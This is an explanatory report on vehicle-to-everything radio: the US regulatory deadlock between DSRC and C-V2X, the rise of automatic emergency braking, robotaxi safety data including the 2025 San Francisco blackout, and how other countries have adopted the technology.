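Although the C in C-V2X stands for "cellular", the technology lets cars communicate directly, without a cell tower. A DSRC radio waits until the channel is quiet before transmitting, as Wi-Fi does. A C-V2X radio picks a slot of time and frequency that appears to be free and keeps using it for a while. Both can carry the same Basic Safety Message, but a receiver built for one cannot decode the other's signals.

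Toyota and General Motors (GM) backed DSRC, which had been road-tested for years. Ford and the chipmaker Qualcomm backed C-V2X, which they expected to have a longer range and to improve along with 5G phone networks. In November 2018 the 5G Automotive Association, an alliance of carmakers and telecoms companies, asked the FCC to waive its rules so that C-V2X could use the band. The Association of Global Automakers and ITS America asked for more time to respond (In Compliance, *Commission Extends Comment Deadline for C-V2X Spectrum Waiver*).

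A carmaker that thought the two technologies equally likely to win had good reason to wait. At 1% penetration, installing a radio a year early would gain its owner about $2. The radio would cost at least $249, with an even chance of using the losing technology, so the expected loss was about $125. Installing both kinds would avoid that risk but make an already unattractive product more expensive. Verizon describes V2X as a "chicken or egg" problem that the rivalry between the technologies made worse.

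Three large carmakers announced plans for V2X anyway, and GM went furthest. It began selling the Cadillac CTS, a luxury saloon, with DSRC in March 2017. In 2018 it promised V2X in a Cadillac crossover by 2023 and later in the rest of the Cadillac range. GM stopped making the CTS in 2019 and did not release a crossover with DSRC.

Toyota had sold cars with DSRC in Japan since 2015. In April 2018 it announced that it would start adding the technology to its American models in 2021 and have it in most of them by the mid-2020s. A year later it suspended the plan, saying that other carmakers had not committed to DSRC and that it needed more federal support for keeping the band for the technology.

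Ford announced in January 2019 that all its new American models would have C-V2X from 2022. The FCC's rules allowed only DSRC at the time, and they still did at the start of 2022.

### The FCC divides the band

On 12 December 2019 the FCC proposed to open the lower 45 MHz to unlicensed use. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT), to which NHTSA belongs, and state highway agencies opposed this. They argued that the remaining 30 MHz was too little for everything they planned and that Wi-Fi next to it would interfere with it.

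In April 2020 carmakers promised to deploy at least five million V2X radios within five years, some in cars and some at the roadside, if the FCC left the whole band alone. The FCC called this "not an impressive commitment" (Hawkins, *The auto industry’s fight with the FCC over ‘vehicle-to-everything’ communication*). Even if all the radios had gone into cars, fewer than 2% of American cars would have had one, and V2V would have covered about 0.03% of encounters.

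On 18 November 2020, the FCC voted unanimously to open the lower 45 MHz of the band to unlicensed devices, at first only indoors, and to keep the upper 30 MHz for vehicles, which would have to change from DSRC to C-V2X. It argued that the services planned for the band had not appeared in 20 years, that other frequencies or technologies could provide the same safety features or already did, and that the public would benefit greatly from faster Wi-Fi. The FCC (2020) wrote that DSRC "has barely been deployed" and, in the printed version of the decision, *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2021), that C-V2X had "gained momentum".

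NHTSA had planned for cars to send their safety messages on a 10 MHz channel between 5.855 and 5.865 GHz, which was now open to Wi-Fi. NHTSA could have moved the messages, because the remaining 30 MHz has room for three such channels. Replacing DSRC, which the FCC had just decided to phase out, was much harder. All the technical requirements in the proposal, and NHTSA's expectations of how well V2V would prevent crashes, were based on DSRC.

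### Neither the old radio nor the new one

For nearly two and a half years after that vote, the United States still allowed DSRC, which it had decided to abolish, but did not yet allow companies to sell its replacement, C-V2X. According to Hogan Lovells' *Allowing unlicensed use in the 5.9 GHz band*, existing DSRC users had to leave the lower 45 MHz within a year of the order taking effect, either by retuning their equipment or by buying new transmitters. The government had not yet set a date for ending DSRC in the upper 30 MHz or finalized rules for C-V2X.

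ITS America and the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials went to court to get the lower 45 MHz back, and a group of radio amateurs asked the judges to strike down the whole order. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected all their arguments in August 2022. The judges had to decide only whether the FCC had acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether it had made the best use of the spectrum. In June 2021, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, had asked the FCC itself to reconsider. The FCC refused in March 2024.

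On 13 December 2021, a group of carmakers, state agencies and equipment makers asked the FCC for permission to use C-V2X before the final rules were ready (FCC, 2023). ITS Digest's *FCC Announces Connected Vehicle Spectrum Waiver* lists Ford, Audi, Jaguar Land Rover and the transport departments of Utah and Virginia among the group's members. The FCC granted the request 16 months later, on 24 April 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Approves C-V2X Technology for Connected Vehicles Ahead of Final ITS Rules* (2023) describes the decision as a nationwide waiver, and USDOT welcomed it, saying it gave the industry the certainty it needed.

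The certainty was limited. The group had to stay within one 20 MHz channel and below a power limit, and could not interfere with federal radar. Every company had to make sure its equipment would comply with the final rules, whatever these turned out to be. That might mean sending a technician to a roadside transmitter, but a carmaker would have had to alter thousands of cars it had already sold.

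NHTSA withdrew the proposed mandate on 20 November 2023. It cited the arrival of C-V2X and the new rules for the band, and concluded that it could not reasonably revise the proposal "at this time". It still believed that V2X held tremendous promise, but wanted significant further analysis before deciding whether any V2V standard was appropriate. Three years after the FCC chose C-V2X, USDOT was still researching whether and how the technology could support safety-critical uses.

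Exactly a year later, on 20 November 2024, the FCC adopted its final rules for C-V2X, which took effect on 11 February 2025. The FCC allowed DSRC users to renew their licences only up to 14 December 2026 (FCC, 2024). On that day all DSRC operations end, and the FCC will delete the remaining DSRC roadside units from its licence records (FCC, 2025).

As of 5 December 2026, the deadline appears to stand. *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)*, a newsletter by the law firm Wiley, lists nothing about V2X on the agenda for the FCC's next meeting, which is on 17 December, three days after the deadline. FCC staff could still grant extensions without a meeting. If they do not, the radios in GM's Cadillacs will no longer have a band to use.

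### A plan in place of a mandate

Between the withdrawal and the final rules, the government tried persuasion. USDOT's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), published in August of that year, sets national targets for V2X but binds nobody and comes with no money of its own. Its main targets are:

| Target | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the National Highway System with V2X | 20% | 50% | 100% |
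| Share of junctions with traffic lights that have V2X, in the 75 largest metropolitan areas | 25% | 50% | 85% |
| Share of all US junctions with V2X | No target | 40% | 75% |
| Large regional projects whose equipment works together | 12 | 25 | 50 |
| Carmakers with suitable vehicles in production | 2 (or committed to it) | No target | 6 |
| Vehicle models that can use the 5.9 GHz band | No target | 5 | 20 |

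The plan is far more ambitious for roads than for cars. It sets no target for the share of new cars with a radio, which determines how often two equipped cars meet. At least 12 of the 20 models in 2036 are to be heavy or commercial vehicles, leaving at most eight ordinary cars. USDOT acknowledged that manufacturers would decide whether to fit radios and might not agree on the business case. In effect, it chose to make the radio useful to its first owners by putting transmitters along the roads, and left communication between cars for later.

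Safety officials welcomed the plan. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes, called it "a vital first step", according to LAist's *U.S. presses the reset button on technology that lets cars talk*.

Two years later most of the work was still in trials. In *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026), USDOT reports on a $60 million programme at three sites, in Arizona, Texas and Utah. Each site had to prove its system was ready before receiving money for the next phase. Texas held its demonstration in July 2026 and Utah in August, while Arizona's was due later in the year. Both demonstrations included vehicles with radios integrated by their manufacturers, so the systems did not depend on add-on devices. In Texas, drivers could hardly see the traffic lights through heavy rain, but the system still sent them the state of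 the lights and warned of possible red-light violations. A demonstration at a chosen junction cannot show how many crashes such warnings would prevent.

There are other projects. USDOT counted about $200 million in active, grant-funded work in 2024 and has since published a prototype map of roadside units, described in *Georgia Event Showcases New Multimodal Trip Planning Tool*. But the national community is small. About 40 people, mainly from state and local agencies, attended a meeting in April 2026 to compare V2X projects, according to the *V2X for TSMO Virtual Peer Exchange Report* (2026) from NOCoE, a centre that helps highway agencies share experience. Money is also short. Chace (2026), the head of ITS America, told a Senate subcommittee in *The Need for Speed* that Delaware had tested its system successfully and would extend it if it could get the funding.

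The meaning of V2X has widened as well. Chace included services that run over the ordinary phone network, such as alerts about nearby fire engines or roadworks in navigation apps like Waze. These need neither a reserved band nor a radio in the other car. However, USDOT considers the phone network better suited to information about the road further ahead, and direct radio better suited to warnings that have to arrive almost instantly. The app alerts don't help the two cars at the blind crossroads, which need an almost instant warning.

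### Who, if anyone, was to blame?

The regulators were slow. NHTSA took over two years to turn its advance notice into a proposal and never finished the rule, and the FCC needed four years to write rules for the technology it had chosen. The delay did the most harm between 2017 and 2019. NHTSA had assumed that half of new cars would have radios in model year 2021. With a final rule in place, carmakers would have been legally bound to use the band that the FCC was considering at the end of 2019. Instead, the band was nearly empty. A faster mandate would also have been risky, because it would have committed the country to DSRC just as part of the industry was moving to C-V2X.

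Slow regulators cannot explain why carmakers did not adopt DSRC in its first decade. From the end of 2003 until Congress took an interest in sharing the band in 2012, DSRC had the whole band to itself, yet no carmaker sold a car with it in the United States. The lack of sales is poor evidence of how valuable the radios would be if every car had one, because the standards were unfinished for most of that time and the network effect would have put off the first buyers even if the finished system had been excellent. NHTSA's simulations cannot settle that question either.

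Lobbying, a popular explanation, seems to account for only part of the outcome. Cable and technology companies lobbied for more Wi-Fi, phone companies and chipmakers for C-V2X, and carmakers and highway agencies to keep what they had. But commissioners of both parties voted for the split, a court upheld it, and the FCC reaffirmed it in 2024 under a chair from the other party. Wi-Fi lobbyists also had an easy case to make because few cars had V2X. *Automakers to Blame for Potential Loss of V2X Spectrum*, an opinion article in Mobility Engineering written before the FCC's decision, argues that millions of cars could already have been exchanging messages if the companies that praised V2X had fitted it.

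The remaining explanation is the FCC's own, that it put an idle band to better use. Given the evidence in 2020, this was a reasonable decision, especially since it kept 30 MHz for vehicles. But the FCC had helped to keep the band idle. It had talked about sharing the band since 2013, which gave carmakers a reason to hold back, and Toyota cited the band's future when it suspended its plans. The FCC's claim that other technology could provide the same safety features was also too broad. Radar and cameras can warn of a slower car ahead, but NHTSA had based its estimate of the benefits on crashes that on-board sensors could not prevent.

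The loss of 45 MHz therefore probably hurt the mandate less than the change of radio, which made years of DSRC testing largely useless as support for a rule. Both would have mattered less if the rule had been final by then. As in the dining philosophers problem, each party was waiting for another to act. Carmakers wanted a guaranteed band, the FCC wanted to see radios in use, and NHTSA wanted a settled technology. The FCC could have offered to protect the band for a fixed period if carmakers fitted an agreed number of radios by an agreed date. The carmakers' 2020 promise was close to such a bargain, but they made it only after the FCC had proposed to take away most of the band.

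## How much safer did cars become without talking to each other?

While regulators argued over vehicle-to-vehicle radios, carmakers put automatic emergency braking in almost every new car sold in the United States without being legally required to. The system uses a camera, a radar or both to estimate how soon the car will hit whatever is ahead. It warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does not. It protects the driver even if no other car has it, so no carmaker had to wait for its rivals to install it.

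### Twenty carmakers and a promise

In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make the system standard. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2016), an insurer-funded research body, brokered the promise with NHTSA. The carmakers agreed to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds (3.9 tonnes) by 2023, and of those weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) by 2026.

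By August 2020, ten automakers had fitted automatic emergency braking to more than 95% of their vehicles, but five were still fitting it to fewer than half (IIHS, *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*, 2020). Three years later, all 20 had met the first target (IIHS, *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*, 2023). Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Ram vehicles, was the last to meet the second, which IIHS announced on 2 December 2026 (*Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*). Reaching nearly all new light vehicles took about seven years, roughly as long as NHTSA spent proposing and then dropping the V2V mandate.

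The standard was modest. A car qualified if it slowed by 10 mph (16 km/h) in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h), or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do much better, partly because IIHS publishes safety ratings and has made its tests harder. It added pedestrians in 2019, and higher speeds, motorcycles and lorry trailers in 2024. The heaviest vehicles had no separate target, and in October 2026 IIHS reported that cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups were still worse than passenger vehicles at preventing frontal crashes.

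### Half of rear-end crashes

*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) measures the system's effect on the road. It comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Nine carmakers listed the equipment on 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, and MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, matched these vehicles with police reports from 16 states.

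The researchers did not know how far each car had travelled, so they used the number of times cars were hit from behind as a rough measure of how much traffic they met. Automatic braking should change how often a car runs into the one in front, but not how often another car runs into it from behind. Suppose cars without the system hit the car ahead 1,000 times and are hit from behind 1,000 times, while cars with the system hit the car ahead 509 times for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.509, a reduction of 49.1%.

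That is the reduction PARTS found, after adjusting for such things as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit:

| Rear-end crashes | Reduction | 95% interval | Model years 2015–17 | Model years 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% | 45.5% | 51.6% |
| With a moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% | 49.1% | 58.5% |
| With a serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% | 36.1% | 44.3% |

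Only the improvement for all crashes is statistically significant. Carmakers could improve the system year by year without asking whether a new version would still work with older cars.

This method would overstate the system's benefit if cars that brake sharply by themselves get hit from behind more often. If automatic braking raised that risk by 5%, the true reduction would be about 47%. An error in the other direction is also likely, because the records show whether a car was built with the system but not whether the driver had switched it off.

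Rear-end crashes make up about a quarter of all crashes, so halving them should prevent roughly one crash in eight. Insurance data show a similar reduction. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that the Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organisation of IIHS, found 13% fewer property damage claims for cars with automatic braking. That is slightly more than the 8% to 11% of crashes that NHTSA hoped V2V would prevent in 2051.

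Rear-end crashes between light vehicles killed 562 people a year in NHTSA's data for 2010 to 2013. A 42% cut would save about 235 of those lives, while NHTSA expected V2V, which was aimed at deadlier crashes, to save 955 to 1,321. The V2V estimate came from simulations and the 235 is based on real crashes, but the gap is large enough to matter.

Other on-board systems have done less. PARTS found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduced injury crashes with people outside vehicles by 8.5%. Lane departure warnings alone had no significant effect on crashes in which cars ran off the road, and adding automatic steering corrections cut those crashes by about 5%. US road deaths did not fall steadily as the technology spread. About 33,000 people a year died in the early 2010s, 40,901 in 2023 and an estimated 36,640 in 2025. Many other things changed over those years, including how much people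 drove, so the effect of automatic braking cannot be determined from these totals.

### The law follows, slowly

NHTSA wrote a much stricter requirement in May 2024. New cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), brake for one at up to 90 mph (145 km/h), and detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. Carmakers had until September 2029 to comply. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how litigation and a regulatory freeze under the Trump administration left them unsure when the rule would take effect, or in what form.

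On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that systems in 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The proposal is open for comments, so the 2029 deadline still stands for now. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group's complaint that the government was speeding up driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking.

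Automatic braking is technically harder at high speed because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 8 metres to stop from 40 km/h, 48 metres from 100 km/h and 101 metres from 145 km/h. At the higher speeds, the system has to recognise an obstacle while it is still far away, without braking for a shadow or a bridge. The 2016 promise covered almost every car quickly because its requirements were modest. The mandate is much more demanding, and no one has to comply with it yet.

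### Driverless cars

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the longest public record of driving with nobody at the wheel. It reports 271.3 million such miles (437 million km) up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same areas, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

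| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Anybody injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first figure is based on three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. If we treat the human rate as exact, chance alone means the reduction could plausibly be from roughly 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, the range is about 79% to 85%. Waymo does not yet publish a separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful one.

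The choice of human benchmark affects the result more than chance does. Waymo raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32% of crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. An earlier study, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, examined insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human drivers and still 90% lower than those for drivers of recent models, many of which have on-board safety systems.

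IIHS independently reached a similar result with a different method. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes, which gives a range of about 60% to 76% if the human rate is again taken as exact. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. However, IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions.

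Some of the difference arises because some driverless cars that crash are empty, with nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger, and estimated that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent gap in how often a crash injures somebody. Empty cars cannot explain the airbag result, since airbags inflate whether or not anybody is aboard.

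NHTSA's case for a V2X mandate rested on junction crashes that it thought on-board sensors could not prevent. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected at human rates. This shows that most junction crashes can be prevented without V2X radio, but it does not refute NHTSA's judgement about ordinary cars, whose sensors mostly faced forwards. A robotaxi has sensors on all sides, never gets distracted and can slow down wherever it cannot see.

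Waymo did least well in rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169. Most of the 88 were probably other people's mistakes, which a car can't prevent just by driving better itself. Jang compared how often driverless cars struck and were struck in the more serious rear-end crashes, and found that they did the striking about an eighth as often as human drivers would (a ratio of 0.12, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23).

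John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* in 2017 that the company's cars communicated with the outside world only when they needed to, because a permanent connection would give hackers a way in. In Waymo's safety data, "V2V" means a crash between two vehicles, not communication between them. The cars do use the phone network to ask human staff for advice, and that link later caused problems.

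### Keeping a safe distance from a stranger

Cars that cannot exchange messages can still follow the same rules. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving-assistance systems, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted to define careful driving mathematically, so that anyone could check whether a car had driven carefully. The rules cover keeping a distance, cutting in, giving way, driving where the view is limited, and avoiding a crash that somebody else is about to cause.

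The distance rule assumes the worst. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, accelerates during that moment, and then brakes at a rate that it can always manage. The gap has to be long enough to prevent a collision even then:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car, *u* is the speed of the front car, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate before it responds, *b* is the rear car's guaranteed braking, and *B* is the hardest braking expected from the front car. If the result is negative, any gap is enough.

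If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 3 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 10.4 metres before it responds and 57.8 metres while braking. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres. A car that keeps this distance, and brakes as the rule requires whenever the gap gets shorter, will not hit the one in front. It can do this without messages from the front car or information about who made it.

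The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. If the front car is a sports car that can brake at 10 m/s², the gap should have been 48 metres. If it hits a wall, it stops faster than any brakes could stop it. The rule also assumes that the sensors measured the speed and distance correctly. RSS is partly a convention, like driving on the right, because carmakers need to agree on the values it assumes. Otherwise, one company's cautious car will get in the way of another's. IEEE published a standard in 2022 that lists the assumptions such models have to make, but it doesn't set the values.

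Without a channel, cars have to keep longer gaps and slow down more often. If the car ahead were a loaded lorry that could brake at no more than 5 m/s², and the car behind learned this from a trustworthy message, a gap of 28 metres would be enough instead of 43. At the blind crossroads, RSS would have car A slow down until it could stop for a car it had not yet seen. At 5 m/s (18 km/h), with the same response time and braking at 6 m/s², it can stop in under 5 metres, which is enough after it passes the corner and can see the whole junction. With a radio in every car, it could keep its speed whenever the road was clear. But with radios in only half of them, receiving no signal would be almost no evidence of a clear road, so it would still have to slow down.

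RSS also does not ensure that anyone gets anywhere. Two cars that wait for each other forever satisfy it perfectly.

### The night the robotaxis stopped

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and mobile phone networks. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent the company's staff a request to confirm the decision first. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in junctions and traffic lanes. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo then told the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back in waves, and that it later updated the software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

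The stalled cars also trapped one another, though each may have been making a sensible decision for itself. In the commentary *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law scholar Smith points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars before others, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. The narrow tunnel in Hayler and colleagues' coordination games and the philosophers' table had the same structure.

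San Francisco's fire department had already counted more than 50 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work in the first eight months of 2023. During the blackout, a city official said that Waymo's cars had impeded emergency vehicles (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*). In Austin, the school district reported about 20 cases in the autumn of 2025 of Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children, and the company recalled its software that December.

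A shared channel would have helped with some of these problems and made no difference to others:

| Problem | Would a shared channel have helped? |
|---|---|
| A human driver running into a robotaxi from behind | Partly. A radio could warn the driver, but so could the other car's own braking system |
| Too many requests for confirmation in a blackout | Partly. A roadside transmitter with backup power could have confirmed that the lights were out |
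| Robotaxis blocking one another | Yes. They could have agreed on who moves first |
| Robotaxis in the way of fire engines | Partly. The engine could announce its route, but the car must still find somewhere to go |
| Passing a stopped school bus | Hardly. The bus was already signalling with lights and a stop sign |

The blocked robotaxis are the clearest case for a channel between cars, and the easiest to fix, because they all belonged to one company. Waymo could link its own cars without a mandate or an industry standard, though the link would have to work without the phone network, such as by direct radio between cars. Once rival fleets share a street, a private link won't be enough. The blackout also shows a risk of depending on infrastructure, since one of the things that failed was the connection between the cars and the people meant to help them. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco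 Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake.

The school bus problem, by contrast, needs better software. Any driver can see a bus with flashing lights and already has a legal rule to follow, so a radio would at most give the car a second chance to notice the bus. Ordinary automatic braking has similar gaps. *AEB Systems More Common But Could Be Better* (Auto Dealer Today, 2023) reports that IIHS found it less effective against motorcycles and large trucks than against cars.

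### Who checks the drivers?

Other people can't easily tell how well cars protect themselves. In the United States, the main evidence comes from a standing NHTSA order, in force since 2021, that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but IIHS found that nobody can calculate a crash rate for the other companies.

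The reports are hard to use. IIHS had to throw out hundreds of duplicates. Waymo and Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, described a car without a driver differently on the same form, so a researcher who searched for Waymo's wording would find almost only Waymo's crashes. The companies also write their own crash accounts. When Jang had a language model judge from these accounts which crashes were serious enough to report to the police, it rejected 46% of the crashes that had involved the police, because the accounts did not mention the police.

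In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a better system called AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which makers and operators of driverless vehicles would have accepted outside assessments and given the agency more data. It withdrew the proposal in 2026, citing the comments it had received, its own reconsideration and progress on other initiatives. IIHS still complains that the present system cannot track safety as driverless fleets grow.

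## Where have V2X and similar shared safety systems been adopted?

No country yet requires V2V in ordinary new cars, and no country has enough equipped cars for drivers to rely on it. The United States is typical in this respect, although other governments made quite different decisions. Aviation and railways eventually adopted shared safety systems because their regulators required them.

### Volkswagen goes first

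Volkswagen adopted V2X on a large scale in Europe, whereas carmakers in the United States had mostly only announced plans to do so. At the end of 2019 it began selling a new Golf with Car2X, a short-range radio based on the same variant of Wi-Fi as DSRC, although no law required it. By 2025 it had built 2.3 million cars with the radio, according to *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025), an article by CARIAD, the group's software company.

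The European Union has about 250 million cars, so these Volkswagens make up roughly 1% of them, and V2V covers less than 0.01% of encounters. The cars are not spread evenly, but even if all of them were in Germany, which has about 49 million cars, they would make up less than 5% of the fleet and V2V would cover about 0.2% of encounters.

A Volkswagen with V2X radio can still receive warnings when no other equipped car is nearby, because road authorities have put transmitters along the roads. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* mentions more than 1,000 roadworks trailers in Germany that warn approaching cars, and roadside units along the whole Austrian motorway network. The European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States' 2025 ITS reports* (2026) counts about 5,900 roadside units across Europe. Warning services cover 32,700 km of the main trans-European road network, but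 on 12,000 km of that they are available only over the mobile phone network.

Volkswagen has become less committed to V2X. The Golf launched with the V2X radio as standard, but the radio is now optional on the Golf and seven other models, and standard only on the electric ID.7. The car's main user also has to switch it on in a menu, so the number of cars built with the radio overstates the number of radios in use.

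The EU tried to settle on a technology in 2019. On 13 March the Commission submitted a delegated act, a detailed rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. The act would have set common technical requirements based on the Wi-Fi technology but would not have required carmakers to fit radios. The GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, urged members of the Parliament to reject it and argued that the car industry was divided. The Parliament let the act through in April, according to Telecompaper's *EU states back mobile industry objections to Commission connected car standards* (2019).

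National governments then quickly changed the outcome. On 26 June, seven said they would object, four supported the act and many were undecided, according to the Council of the European Union's *Decision to raise objections to the delegated act* (2019). Eight days later, 21 were against it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council confirms objection to delegated act* (2019), and the Council formally objected on 8 July.

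Europe had the same dispute over radios as the United States, and its attempt to end the dispute failed. Volkswagen started selling its radio a few months later anyway, and several countries went ahead with services that combine short-range radio with the phone network. A Chinese newspaper report, *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026), lists Volkswagen, Audi, BMW and Mercedes-Benz among the companies that have chosen C-V2X as their next technology. If they switch without also keeping the old radio, their new cars will not be able to communicate directly with the 2.3 million already built.

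### Toll gates and blind junctions in Japan

Japan had none of these disputes. It reserved a band at 760 MHz and settled on one standard. Its largest carmaker, Toyota, backed the technology and in September 2015 announced ITS Connect for three models (Toyota, 2015). The system informs drivers about traffic signals and about vehicles and pedestrians in their blind spots. Toyota hoped it would reduce crashes near junctions, which made up about 40% of all crashes in Japan.

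Three years later Toyota had sold about 121,000 equipped vehicles, roughly 0.2% of the cars in Japan. Toyota's slides, *つながるクルマがもたらす新たなスマートモビリティ社会* (2018), also compare Japan, which had more equipped vehicles, with the United States, which had more roadside equipment. Japan had transmitters at only 83 junctions, or 0.7 for every 1,000 equipped vehicles. The United States had about 3,500 roadside units but only 18,500 equipped vehicles, including experimental ones, or 189 units for every 1,000 vehicles.

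It is hard to blame the American result on regulators alone, because the network effect was enough to keep uptake low even in a country with a settled frequency band and a single radio technology.

The same slides describe another car radio that was widely adopted, the one in Japan's electronic toll system, which lets drivers pass a toll gate without stopping. About 0.9% of drivers at the gates used it in December 2001, and about 90% did by the end of 2011. Toyota credits toll discounts and cheaper devices. Unlike V2V, the toll radio was useful to its first owner immediately, because it needed only a gate with a receiver, which toll road operators could install themselves. But Toyota expected 70% of the toll radios sold in 2013 to remain in use after ten years and 10% after twenty, so any change to the standard would have to allow for old equipment for decades.

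Japan's choice of 760 MHz also sets it apart from the United States, the EU, China and India, which all use the 5.9 GHz band. The chipmaker Qualcomm is adding the Japanese frequency to its products to avoid making separate hardware (Telecompaper's *Qualcomm to add Japanese V2X frequency to Snapdragon auto chips*).

### Korea's quarrel and China's pilot cities

South Korea began V2X trials in 2014 and put 50 billion won into a large round of them in 2019. Its science ministry then insisted on C-V2X while its transport ministry held to DSRC, and the dispute lasted about two years. C-V2X won, but by then the government had cut the trials back heavily, and the nationwide system they were meant to prepare for never followed, according to 정 (2026), *지능형 교통체계 혁신 '골든타임'…5G 승부수 삼아야*.

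China chose C-V2X early and spent heavily on roadside equipment. Five ministries named 20 pilot cities in July 2024, and by early 2026 the country had more than 11,000 roadside units. Beijing's Yizhuang district has coverage over 60 square kilometres. Yet only 4.03% of new passenger cars, or 344,000, had C-V2X as standard equipment in the first half of 2026.

If the share of new cars with the radio never rose, V2V between Chinese cars could never cover more than 0.16% of encounters. The number of equipped cars grew by 13.6% over the year before. At that rate, and with steady car sales, it would take more than 22 years for the share to reach 71%, the minimum needed for V2V to eventually cover half of encounters.

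According to 范, carmakers held back because China's C-V2X standards are recommendations, so a car can go on sale without meeting them, and companies saw no reason to pay for a safety feature that buyers cannot see. A vice-president of a C-V2X supplier told the newspaper that some carmakers thought a large screen did more for sales. The supplier has an interest in blaming its customers, and the executive also said that the radio was now very cheap to fit. But the explanation is plausible, because the radio is of little use to a buyer until many other cars have one.

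The Chinese government is now adding pressure through the 2027 version of its new-car safety rating, which will make the three existing C-V2X tests harder and add three more, including one of warnings about a car hidden from view. Tougher ratings helped improve automatic braking in the United States.

The other is compulsion, beginning with commercial vehicles. In July 2026 the transport ministry published a draft national standard for comment. It would require new commercial buses, lorries and tractor units to leave the factory with a C-V2X radio, starting 25 months after the standard takes effect. A wider mandate is much less certain. 范 reports that officials have begun work on a compulsory standard for vehicles generally, with a working group of several dozen organisations, but the only source is an anonymous person in the C-V2X business.

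### India's deadline

India has proposed the most extensive mandate. In early August 2026, its road transport ministry published a draft that would require V2V in every newly manufactured vehicle, including motorcycles, cars, buses and lorries, from 1 October 2028. From October 2027, any vehicle that already had V2V would have to meet a new national standard, AIS-230. According to Business Today's *India's next road safety upgrade* (2026), the standard specifies C-V2X, and the government had already freed the band from 5.875 to 5.925 GHz from licensing in June. India therefore settled the frequencies and the type of radio before it proposed the mandate, which the United States never did.

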